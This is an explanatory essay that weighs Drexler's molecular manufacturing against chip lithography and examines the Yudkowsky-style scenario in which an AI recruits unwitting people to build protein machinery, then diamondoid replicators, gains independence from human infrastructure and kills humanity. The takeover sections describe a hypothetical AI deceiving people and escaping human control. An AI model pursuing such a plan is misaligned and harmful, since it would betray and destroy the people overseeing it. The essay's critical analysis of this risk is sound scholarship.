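# Chip lithography, Drexler's molecular manufacturing and the nanobot route to AI takeover

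## Drexler's molecular manufacturing and its place in AI takeover scenarios

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products with nearly every atom in its intended place, using programmable machines of molecular size to join reactive molecules at chosen positions. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in the 1980s, and later writers also call it atomically precise manufacturing. Nobody has built such a machine. Some AI takeover scenarios depend on the idea. In them, a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, designs molecular machines and has them built, which lets it gain lasting control over humanity or eliminate it. Sceptics reply that engineers learned to shape matter at the scale of nanometres by making computer chips with photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, while Drexler's programme stalled.

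### The nanometre and the two meanings of "nanotechnology"

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart, so a nanometre spans six or seven of them. Many viruses are around 100 nanometres across, a small bacterium about 1,000 and a human red blood cell about 7,000. Drexler (2006) notes in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his 1986 book, that a bacterium is roughly 10,000 times the size of an atom, and a mosquito roughly 10,000 times the size of a bacterium.

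Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, before Drexler used it, and meant something different by it. His subject was precision machining, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Nanotechnology Timeline*; the Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, describes it as semiconductor processing with control on the order of a nanometre. Taniguchi looked at past improvements in machining accuracy and predicted that industry would need accuracy of about one nanometre in the 21st century, according to *The 50th Anniversary of Nanotechnology* by Jun Taniguchi, his successor at the university. This is a top-down approach, in which the engineer starts with a lump of material and carves or prints ever smaller features into it.

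The physicist Richard Feynman argued in a 1959 lecture that the laws of physics do not rule out moving matter atom by atom. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed a way to do this by building up from molecules. People would learn to design proteins, use them as parts for molecular machinery, and use that machinery to position reactive chemical groups with atomic precision. The abstract describes this as a way of "sidestepping obstacles facing conventional microtechnology". Drexler presented the programme to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and supplied the engineering calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992).

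Drexler himself drew the contrast with chipmaking. In *Engines of Creation* he put silicon chips in the same class as flint axes. Both, he wrote, come from "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups rather than one by one, and a transistor of the mid-1980s still contained trillions of them. He expected the molecular alternative to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", which would mean by 2036 at the latest. Researchers who worked on fine particles, thin coatings and small transistors adopted the word "nanotechnology" for what they were already doing, and by Drexler's account the organisers of the American funding programme launched in 2001 excluded molecular manufacturing from it. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is closer to Taniguchi's meaning of the word than to Drexler's.

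### What an assembler would do

The central machine in the programme is the assembler. A chemist who wants to alter a large molecule usually mixes it with smaller ones and lets them collide. If the large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, mixing will seldom replace only the one the chemist wants to change. An assembler would hold the molecule still and press a reactive group against the chosen spot, so that the bond forms only there. Making bonds by mechanical positioning in this way is called mechanosynthesis.

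Drexler sketched an assembler of about a million atoms, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in fuel and small molecules. A mechanism behind the box reads a molecular tape, whose pattern triggers each movement of the arm and each change of the tool at its tip. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, compares the assembler to an industrial robot and to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers could put atoms into almost any reasonable arrangement. He has since been more guarded. He told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, as GiveWell reports in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

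Drexler's best argument that any of this is possible is the living cell. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA, which makes it a programmable machine that builds molecules. Bacteria swim with a rotary motor made of protein. Heat constantly shakes these parts, yet some cells copy their DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because they have other machinery that proofreads the copy. Biologists have taken ribosomes apart into more than fifty separate molecules, mixed these in a test tube and got working ribosomes back, so the machinery doesn't depend on being inside something alive. Drexler concluded that assemblers "definitely are feasible" because molecular machines already perform a range of basic functions, and engineers can combine parts with those functions into more complex machines.

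The ribosome proves that molecular machinery can follow a program, and a dividing cell proves that such machinery can copy itself. But both work in water and consist largely of soft, folded chains. Protein machines "quit when dried, freeze when chilled, and cook when heated", Drexler wrote, so engineers would use them only to build a second generation from something tougher. He granted that no cell makes diamond fibre, and explained that evolution proceeds by small changes, which gave no opportunity to replace protein. That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a natural example, but it leaves the second generation without the kind of proof that the first has. Critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley and the physicist Richard Jones have concentrated on the parts of the proposal that go beyond biology.

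The tougher material was to be diamondoid, Drexler's term for stiff, densely bonded solids that resemble diamond. In *Design of Diamondoid Nanomachines*, he favours versions with many other atoms mixed in with the carbon. He gives three constraints that point to such materials: predictability, stability and control of position despite thermal vibration. If an arm's tip has stiffness *s*, heat displaces it by a typical distance of √(*kT*/*s*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a tip with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre is displaced by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the spacing between bonded carbon atoms, so it would often miss its target. At 10 newtons per metre, the displacement falls to about 0.02 nanometres. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains why diamond is the obvious candidate: carbon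 is light, forms very strong bonds and can bond to four neighbours at once.

### Why the machines would have to copy themselves

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large enough for a person to hold. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms per second would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble one gram.

Drexler proposed having assemblers build more assemblers. He estimated that the arms, tape reader, chemical processors and small mechanical computer of a self-copying system would total less than 150 million atoms, and rounded up to a billion to leave room for error. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium divides in good conditions. In ten hours the original machine could build only 36 copies by itself, but if every copy also builds,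 the population doubles 36 times and reaches about 68.7 billion (2³⁶), consistent with the "over 68 billion" in *Engines of Creation*.

Those 68 billion machines would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams if they were made of carbon. The population would reach a gram after 46 doublings, in just under thirteen hours. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton within a day and outweigh the Earth on the second day, but he noted that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then.

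Drexler's rate of a million a second is an assumption based on the fastest enzymes. Each of those enzymes repeats a single reaction, whereas an assembler would have to move to a new position and often change tools. The exact rate doesn't matter very much, because a replicator that needed a full day for each copy would still reach a gram in 46 days and a ton in 66. These figures hold only if there is a first machine that can make all of its own parts and has the energy, instructions and raw materials to keep doing so.

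Drexler later gave up part of this picture. In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, he writes that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", and that *Nanosystems* describes simpler and more efficient systems the size of a desktop appliance. He estimates that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. Such a factory could presumably make the parts for another one, so the number of factories could still grow by doubling. But his revised picture no longer includes free-living microscopic replicators, and even in 1986 he expected sensible designs to require specially prepared materials. The best-known takeover scenario, by contrast, uses a replicator that lives on sunlight and air.

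### Yudkowsky's scenario

That scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued Drexler's case as early as 2007 in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology "Scientific"?*, where he suggested that Drexler would answer his critics by saying that his designs extrapolate from standard physics, so anyone who calls them unworkable must be inventing new physics. The version people now quote is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In this version, a very capable AI with an internet connection gets unwitting people to help make a first generation of molecular machinery out of proteins. That machinery builds a stronger generation, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These multiply, spread through the atmosphere,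 and kill everybody at about the same moment.

Drexler proposed the two-stage plan, protein first and diamondoid second, in the 1980s. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is confusing because it refers to artificial replicators about the size of bacteria. Chemists also already use "diamondoid" for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Yudkowsky has since mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria. Taken literally, that phrase also describes ordinary bacteria, because the backbone of every protein is held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons.

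*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes his meaning clearer. The wording has changed, but the proposed machine is the same. A carbon–carbon bond in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule (half a billionth of a billionth of a joule). The forces that keep a folded protein in shape are at best ten times weaker and may be hundreds of times weaker or more. A structure under load fails at its weakest joints, so the argument is that a machine with strong bonds throughout could cut through living cells, which have no comparable defence.

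Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound, by which he makes two claims. The first, about physics, is that published analyses such as *Nanosystems* use deliberately cautious assumptions, so matter allows at least what they describe. For instance, Drexler designed computers out of sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics, not because he thought they made the best possible computers. The second, about strategy, is that a mind much more capable than Yudkowsky's would find a plan at least as good as his, so he is not predicting that events will follow this one.

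The second claim depends on the first, and both need further support. A device can be consistent with physics and still be out of reach for an AI that has limited time and must rely on other people's laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this distinction, but their best guess is that a superintelligence could build such a device, because the problem seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" with a fairly short phase of testing. Drexler suggested a milder version of this idea in 1986. He expected engineers to design molecular machines on computers years before anyone could build them, so the hardware might appear very suddenly once it became possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their guess is not critical to their book, whose takeover story does not involve atomically precise manufacturing.

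AI takeover scenarios include nanotechnology, even though there are less exotic ways to kill people, because an AI would also have to survive without them. The research group AI Impacts objects to *AGI Ruin* that an AI which killed all humans under present conditions would destroy itself, because it runs on electricity from power plants that humans operate. It would also need replacement chips. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says independence would require AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, able to maintain themselves and keep growing without human labour.

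Yudkowsky agrees about the dependence and builds his argument around it. In *AGI Ruin*, he uses the scenario to illustrate his claim that a sufficiently capable AI could reach overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". He has said elsewhere that an engineered pandemic cannot replace nanotechnology in his argument, because an AI would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. Replicators would supply that manufacturing. In the supplement, they double in number every hour and join together into larger structures such as power plants. They would have to produce both electricity and computing hardware before the AI could safely use them to kill people.

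In 1986, Drexler described a similar dependence in robots. He wrote that a self-copying factory built from conventional machinery would need chips, and that chip-making equipment is too bulky to fit inside a small replicator. The designer could supply ready-made chips, but the factory would then depend on the industry that made them, which Drexler thought would help to keep it "on a firm leash". Molecular replicators would not depend on such an industry, because their parts are atoms. Present AI systems have the same dependence as the robotic factory, since they run on processors from an industry that people operate.

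## Lithography reached the nanometre: the argument and its limits

Chipmakers print those processors using photolithography, which puts billions of transistors on a piece of silicon the size of a fingernail. Whether that success counts against nanobots depends a good deal on what the process controls.

### How a fab prints a chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and coats it with the material it will shape. Imboden and Bishop (2014) describe the next steps in *Top-down nanomanufacturing*. The fab covers the coating with a film of light-sensitive polymer, called the resist. Light transfers a pattern to the resist from a mask, a plate that holds the design for that one layer. A chemical developer removes the resist wherever light struck it. Etching then cuts into the uncovered material while the remaining resist protects the rest, and the fab strips the resist away. It deposits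 the next material and repeats the process with a different mask until the transistors and their wiring are complete.

The optics shrink the mask's image on its way to the wafer. After each exposure the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced of these machines. An electron beam draws the mask slowly, bit by bit, but the fab can then use the mask hundreds or thousands of times, and each exposure prints a large area at once. This is why transistors are so cheap. Imboden and Bishop put their price in 2014 at billionths of a dollar each.

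Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength. Chipmakers moved from blue light at 436 nanometres through several kinds of ultraviolet to 193 nanometres, and then to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin in a vacuum. Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the mask is also a mirror.

### Twelve nanometres, seven nanometres and "2 nm"

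The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the design of the mask, and its physical limit is 0.25. Taking 0.3 as a realistic value, the two kinds of EUV machine now in use come out as follows:

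- at an aperture of 0.33, 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres
- at an aperture of 0.55, 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.55 ≈ 7 nanometres

IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* gives about 13 and 8 nanometres, which corresponds to a slightly larger k₁. These figures are half-pitches, meaning half the distance between the centres of neighbouring parallel lines. Fabs can go somewhat finer by printing two slightly offset patterns, which takes extra steps.

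A silicon crystal repeats its structure every 0.54 nanometres, so a 12-nanometre line is about 22 repeats wide and a 7-nanometre line about 13. Silicon has some 50 atoms in every cubic nanometre, so a 12-nanometre cube holds around 90,000 atoms and a 7-nanometre cube around 20,000. Drexler complained in 1986 that a transistor contained trillions of atoms. Chipmakers have since cut that number enormously, but they still handle atoms thousands at a time.

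None of these dimensions is 2 nanometres, although "2 nm" chips are on sale. Such names once matched a real measurement. Intel made its first microprocessor in 1971 with a "10 micrometre process", and its transistors were no more than 10 micrometres apart. The names kept shrinking after they stopped matching any measurement, and McKenzie (2023), writing in Physics World, describes them as essentially marketing. A real 2-nanometre feature would be about ten silicon atoms across. On a "2 nm" chip, the gates, which switch the transistors on and off, are closer to 50 nanometres apart. IBM's demonstration chip of that generation has 333 million transistors per square millimetre, so each one takes up, on average, the area of a square 55 nanometres on a side.

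The wiring is tighter. Cutress (2026) reports in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* that the research institute imec expects the closest metal lines in this generation to repeat about every 21 nanometres, down from 40 in the "7 nm" generation. Half of that spacing is about 10.5 nanometres, below the 12 worked out above, so fabs with the older EUV machines use multiple exposures for the most demanding layers.

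### Production and its costs in late 2026

The machines with an aperture of 0.55, which the industry calls High NA, have only just entered production. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel now uses them for certain layers of some of its laptop processors. ASML (2026) reported that by September Intel had put more than a million wafers through them, including wafers for testing and research. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* reports that the older machines can print the same layers at matching yields, so for now Intel is mostly gaining experience.

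TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple among others, is holding back on High NA because it considers the technology too expensive for the near term, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. Cutress cites an estimate that one High NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, so it saves money only where it replaces several. The wider cone of light also halves the area the machine can print at once, so the largest chips have to be stitched together from two exposures. Each step in shrinking costs more than the last, but on imec's roadmap High NA keeps wires shrinking into the 2030s.

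A High NA machine costs about $380 million and arrives in around 250 crates. Intel says the first one it installed weighs 165 tons. A fab also needs buildings, clean air and much other equipment. McKenzie puts the price of a TSMC plant designed for "2 nm" chips at $33 billion, against $15–20 billion for plants of the "5 nm" generation. Money alone would not be enough, because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. ASML has relied on the German firm ZEISS for the optics in all its lithography systems since the late 1980s. Nothing in this chain, including the chips and the lithography machines, can copy itself.

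### The argument against nanobots

From these facts and the history of Drexler's programme, a sceptic can build the following argument:

1. Engineers gained control of matter at the nanometre scale from the top down, through lithography.
2. The assemblers that Drexler expected to provide such control from the bottom up have not arrived.
3. The technology that did arrive depends on huge factories and a worldwide supply chain, and it does not copy itself.
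4. Therefore takeover scenarios that rely on self-copying nanobots deserve little credence.

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. *The future of lithography*, an essay on where chipmaking might go next, calls the process "top-down nanotechnology" but draws no conclusion about assemblers. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, by a writer who trained in the field, accepts both that chips are perhaps nanotechnology's most pervasive success and that the assembler picture failed, but it is about hype and doesn't discuss AI takeover. Richard Jones has mainly argued that Drexler's machines face serious obstacles, which is a separate question from how well chipmakers have done.

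The same essay shows that the opening premise is too simple, because chemists also learned to control matter at this scale, working from the bottom up. Quantum dots, crystals between 1 and 10 nanometres across whose colour depends on their size, went into television screens, and lipid nanoparticles carried the mRNA in Covid vaccines. Lithography was the most lucrative route to the nanometre but not the only one, and none of these successes required an assembler.

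The contrast between fabs and assemblers, however, is common ground. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into the risks of molecular manufacturing, worried that it could produce weapons in quantity "with an extremely small manufacturing base". A fab is close to the opposite extreme. Drexler made a similar point when he wrote that chipmaking equipment was too bulky for a small replicator.

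### Cannell's argument from efficiency

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on deep learning and graphics processors, regards chip lithography as the practical form of top-down nanotechnology. He also accepts the conclusion about nanobots, but for physical reasons. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues that chips are close to their physical limits and that living cells already work at theirs, so nanobots would improve little on either.

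Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's expectation that nanotechnology would give an AI far better computers as well as far better replicators. Yudkowsky had written that the human brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. The relevant minimum is the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is *kT* ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules per operation, about 35 times the minimum for erasing a single bit. Cannell thinks that is too little, because each synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping a switch, and because reliable erasure takes well over the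 theoretical minimum.

Cannell's argument about cells bears more directly on nanobots. He writes that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with close to the least possible energy. He calls them "pareto optimal", meaning that no design could do better on one measure without doing worse on another. This has some support. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics requires. If that is right, even a perfect replicator could not cut that heat by much more than 80 per cent, far less than the thousandfold or millionfold improvements that people associate with nanotechnology.

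Cannell's critics had two main replies. One is that he assumes computers that erase information. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information, and a reversible computer, which avoids erasure, could in principle use less. Cannell agrees that his limits do not cover such machines, but answers that they would probably be large, sensitive to noise and restricted in what they could usefully compute, and that nobody is close to building a practical one. This is a reasonable answer about what an AI could do within weeks, the case he cares about most, but a poor one about what physics permits.

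The other reply is that energy efficiency is one measure among many. In the discussion under Cannell's post, Oliver Habryka objected that an AI could build a brain the size of a factory and run it from a power station. Another commenter recalled that a user called Vaniver had earlier told Cannell that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. This commenter also listed measures on which human bodies are nowhere near any physical limit, such as physical tasks completed per second.

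This second reply seems to me decisive where replicators are concerned, though Habryka and the others were arguing mostly about brains.

Yudkowsky's case for diamondoid machines rests on the strength of their bonds, and Cannell's energy calculations don't affect that argument. A replicator that wasted twice as much energy as a bacterium could still spread if no living thing could eat or infect it.

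Cannell also allows for more danger than his conclusion suggests. He writes in his follow-up that the most viable kinds of nanotechnology would be very similar to biology, and he concedes in his first post that an AI might kill much of humanity with an engineered virus, although he expects that wiping people out this way would be hard. If he is right about efficiency, the best possible nanobot resembles a living cell, and cells copy themselves without fabs and have spread over most of the planet.

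### Printing small features and placing chosen atoms

The historical argument has a different weakness in its step from lithography to assemblers, because printing a small feature and placing a chosen atom are separate abilities. Light exposes a region of resist, and etching then removes whatever atoms lie beneath it. A transistor still works if some of its atoms are out of place. An assembler would have to select a particular atom or molecule, bring it to a particular point in three dimensions and make it form a particular bond.

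Chipmaking comes close to the atomic scale in two ways. Intel's newest High NA machine aligns one layer with another to within 0.7 nanometres, according to The Next Web, a distance little more than one repeat of the silicon crystal. Fabs can also add or remove material one atomic layer at a time, as *The future of lithography* notes. But the machine aligns a whole pattern at once, and the layer techniques act on a whole surface, so neither lets an engineer single out one atom.

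That essay describes lithography as "tantalizingly close to atomic precision" because it prints features a few tens of nanometres wide and the shortest atomic bonds are about 0.1 nanometres long. The gap is a factor of several hundred in length and many millions in volume. More importantly, further shrinking would not close it. Imboden and Bishop explain that lithography deposits far more material than the device needs and then removes the excess. For devices of a few atoms, it would be impractical and perhaps impossible to deposit many atoms and remove all but one. Engineers would need methods that place each atom where they want it from the start.

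Such methods exist, and they are extremely slow. Imboden and Bishop describe a rule of thumb, Tennant's law, that holds roughly across many ways of making small things:

T = α × L⁵

In the formula T = αL⁵, T is the area a method can pattern in a given time, L is the size of its smallest feature and α is a constant. Two of the five powers of L come from the number of dots needed to fill an area. The other three come from the time each dot takes, which rises as the dots get smaller. Going from 10 nanometres to 1 nanometre therefore makes patterning the same area 100,000 times slower. An atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a sharp tip, could build a transistor atom by atom, but the result could never compete on price with a printed one.

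Tennant's law explains why the chip industry had no reason to adopt atomic placement, and it is a real obstacle to scaling up today's instruments. It is less of an objection to Drexler, who proposed multiplying the number of arms by having them build more arms. Researchers have taken a small step in that direction by making arrays of up to 11 million tips that write with molecular ink, but the arrays are conventionally manufactured and their tips do not build more tips.

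So the success of lithography is weak evidence about whether assemblers are possible. Chipmakers would have shrunk their transistors whether assemblers were impossible or possible but very hard to build, because each generation of chips found paying customers and nobody needed an assembler to produce the next.

The 165-ton machine that prints lines 7 nanometres wide is large because it works from a distance. It has to collect a wide cone of very short-wavelength light, and ASML says that each optical component must sit within a nanometre of its correct position. A sceptic might infer from the machine's size that finer control needs even bigger equipment, but at least one kind of molecular machine, the ribosome, works without it. A ribosome is only about 25 nanometres across, so it would fit between two gates on a "2 nm" chip.

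The comparison does count against Drexler as a forecaster. Forty years after he classed chips with flint axes as products of crude technology, lithography is still improving and his own method has produced no assembler. That is a reason to be cautious about his timetable, but it has less bearing on his calculations, which could be sound even if his timing was wrong.

The conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that larger self-copying machines, or hybrids of machinery and living tissue, would have much the same practical consequences as Drexler's nanobots, and doubts about assemblers do not rule these out.

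The historical argument now rests only on the fact that nobody has built an assembler. That fact would count heavily if well-funded laboratories had tried for decades and run into physical barriers, but much less if few people ever tried.

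## Why no assembler has been built: theory and the laboratory record

Very few laboratories have ever tried to build an assembler. For most of the past forty years, proponents relied on calculations that critics distrusted, and their best-known debate ended in 2003 without an experiment that could settle the argument.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 drew him into nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of public funding for it. But he did not believe assemblers could be built, and in his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

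In passages that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, Smalley argued that the electrons holding an atom in place respond to every other atom nearby, so a machine inserting one atom would also have to control all its neighbours, with an arm for each. The arms would not fit, because they are made of atoms too and the space is only about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it and often fail to come off in the right place. He described both problems as fundamental.

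Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes work without a finger for every atom, and so would assemblers. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of Drexler's allies, gave the chemical details in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Many reactions involve only two reactants, so an experimenter can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which images a surface by measuring the current between it and a very close probe. As for stickiness, some reactions would certainly leave the atom stuck to the tool, but a designer need only use reactions that release it.

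Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes his letter and three more, and in the first of these three Smalley changed his argument. He took it as agreed that fingers could not work and asked what would do the job instead. If the answer was something like an enzyme, he argued, the machine would need water inside it, and chemistry in water cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or titanium. If the machine was to work dry, it would need an enzyme-like chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", which he asked Drexler to describe.

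Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Citing *Nanosystems*, he predicted millions of reaction steps a second, with the reliability of switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or pick another target.

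Smalley was not persuaded, and wrote that two molecules pushed together by a robot arm will react, but mostly not in the way you want. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm controls only a few of them. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably were more than "a very, very short list". He argued that the tool on the end of the arm would have to resemble an enzyme, so it would need a liquid.

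Smalley never showed that only an enzyme in a liquid can steer a reaction. Drexler had pointed out that chemists already produce metals, semiconductors and diamond by other means, and Smalley did not address this in his last letter. Smalley's case had also weakened. In 2001 he claimed there were two fundamental barriers, but by the end of 2003 he was arguing that Drexler had failed to persuade him. Drexler supplied no list of tested reactions. His figures for speed and reliability came from theory, and he only outlined how engineers would get from molecular machines that work in water to machines that work in a vacuum.

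### Jones's objection

Richard Jones accepts that living cells prove sophisticated molecular machinery can exist, and he does not say that assemblers are impossible, but he thinks Drexler learned the wrong lesson from cells. *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, describes how different physics is at the scale of molecular machines. Heat constantly jostles every part (Brownian motion), surfaces attract one another strongly, and water is so viscous for such small objects that momentum hardly matters. A gear train designed like a clock would have to work despite these effects, whereas cells make use of them. Cells' parts find each other through random motion and stick together in the right arrangement, and their motors work by changing shape. Jones therefore told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that he was more optimistic about the soft route, which builds molecular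 machines from materials such as DNA, than about scaled-down mechanical engineering.

Part of this applies only to machines that work in water. Drexler's factory would run in a sealed vacuum, where viscosity doesn't matter. But heat and surface forces would still affect it, and sealing a machine off from the world creates other problems, which Jones described in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines, 2005).

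Three of those challenges interact. The first is whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers drew diamondoid gears with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has its proper number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. Real surfaces often rearrange, and some small diamond clusters become coated in graphite-like carbon. The second is thermal vibration. Jones agrees with Drexler's calculation that a stiff arm can hold its tip steady to within an atom's width, but he points out that a working machine has many moving parts, all of which wobble, as do their mountings. The third is friction. Machines this small have a very large surface area relative to their volume, and where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction produces heat, which makes the vibration worse and the parts less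 stable.

The fourth and fifth challenges are the motor and the intake for raw material. *Nanosystems* includes an ingenious electrostatic motor, but only in outline, and it depends on electrons jumping across gaps that must stay very exact even as the parts wobble. The intake must let raw material into the sealed interior while keeping out every stray molecule of water or oxygen. Drexler's supporters cite the pumps in cell membranes as a precedent. Jones replies that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they occasionally let through the wrong ion. He says a cell can tolerate such errors but a diamondoid machine could not. The fifth challenge would be hardest for the replicators in Yudkowsky's scenario, because they would have to take in their raw material from open air.

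Jones's last challenge was how to get from current technology to the first working system. Freitas wanted to develop scanning probe microscopes until they could carry out a true mechanosynthetic step, while Drexler still preferred to start from soft machines. Jones thought Freitas's plan was interesting science but formidably difficult. He could not see how Drexler's plan would work, because it required moving between "two completely incompatible environments".

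Jones phrased each challenge as a research question and said what calculation or experiment would help to answer it. The challenges do not prove impossibility, and he did not claim that they did.

### Whether anyone tried

Twenty years later, Jones saw little progress on these questions, and he considers three explanations. Many of Drexler's supporters favour a political one, that a conservative scientific establishment blocked the work. The practical explanation is that they underestimated how hard it would be, and the conceptual one is that they chose the wrong design principles.

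Jones rejects the political explanation. He writes that science is decentralised and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent career move. He adds that the quarrel was largely American, so if molecular nanotechnology were easy, China would have built it. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the supporters' complaint didn't depend on the work being easy. Drexler told Smalley that it needed a coordinated engineering effort and could not come out of "a collection of uncoordinated science projects". A country that ran no such effort would not have built it, even if the American quarrel had no influence there.

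Few people dispute that the funding was small. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that the arrival of assemblers depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. They suggested a date of 2015 to 2019 by analogy with replicating blocks, which took 45 years to go from the first hand-operated version (1957) to the first automatic one (2002). They added the same 45 years to experiments of the early 1970s in which biologists reassembled an amoeba from parts. The date has passed, but the analogy deserved little confidence to begin with, and the field did not get the budgets they had in mind. In the comments under his 2005 post, Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would reject it, offer $2 million for preliminary studies, and look again in two years. He denied any conspiracy, saying that very few scientists applied for such money because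 very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working".

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council included one in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 assessment of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee did not find molecular manufacturing impossible, but it found that while people could calculate the performance of such systems in theory, they could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency the systems would eventually achieve. Neither camp got the verdict it wanted. The committee recommended funding experiments that could be tied to the theoretical models, which is close to what Jones had proposed the year before.

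In 2008 a British research council awarded Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who had criticised Freitas's proposals in detail, about £1.7 million for five years of work on mechanosynthesis. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pressing on them, but did not build anything from diamond. One modest grant with a modest result is weak evidence against assemblers. The scepticism of experts who never applied for funding is some evidence, but it is only as good as their reasons, and an experiment has since tested some of those reasons.

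### Moving atoms, 1990 to 2025

Physicists began moving single atoms in 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface. Those atoms only rested on the metal, and breaking and making strong bonds is harder. The usual method has been to use electrons from the tip to knock hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface one at a time. In 2003, the year of the Drexler–Smalley letters, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka pulled a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back using only the mechanical pressure of a tip. So positional chemistry in the narrowest sense already existed when Smalley wrote that nobody could make it work reliably, but it had not been done with carbon and was not repeatable.

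Little had changed by 2023, when titotal surveyed diamondoid research and found a small, largely theoretical field in which no one had built any diamondoid parts.

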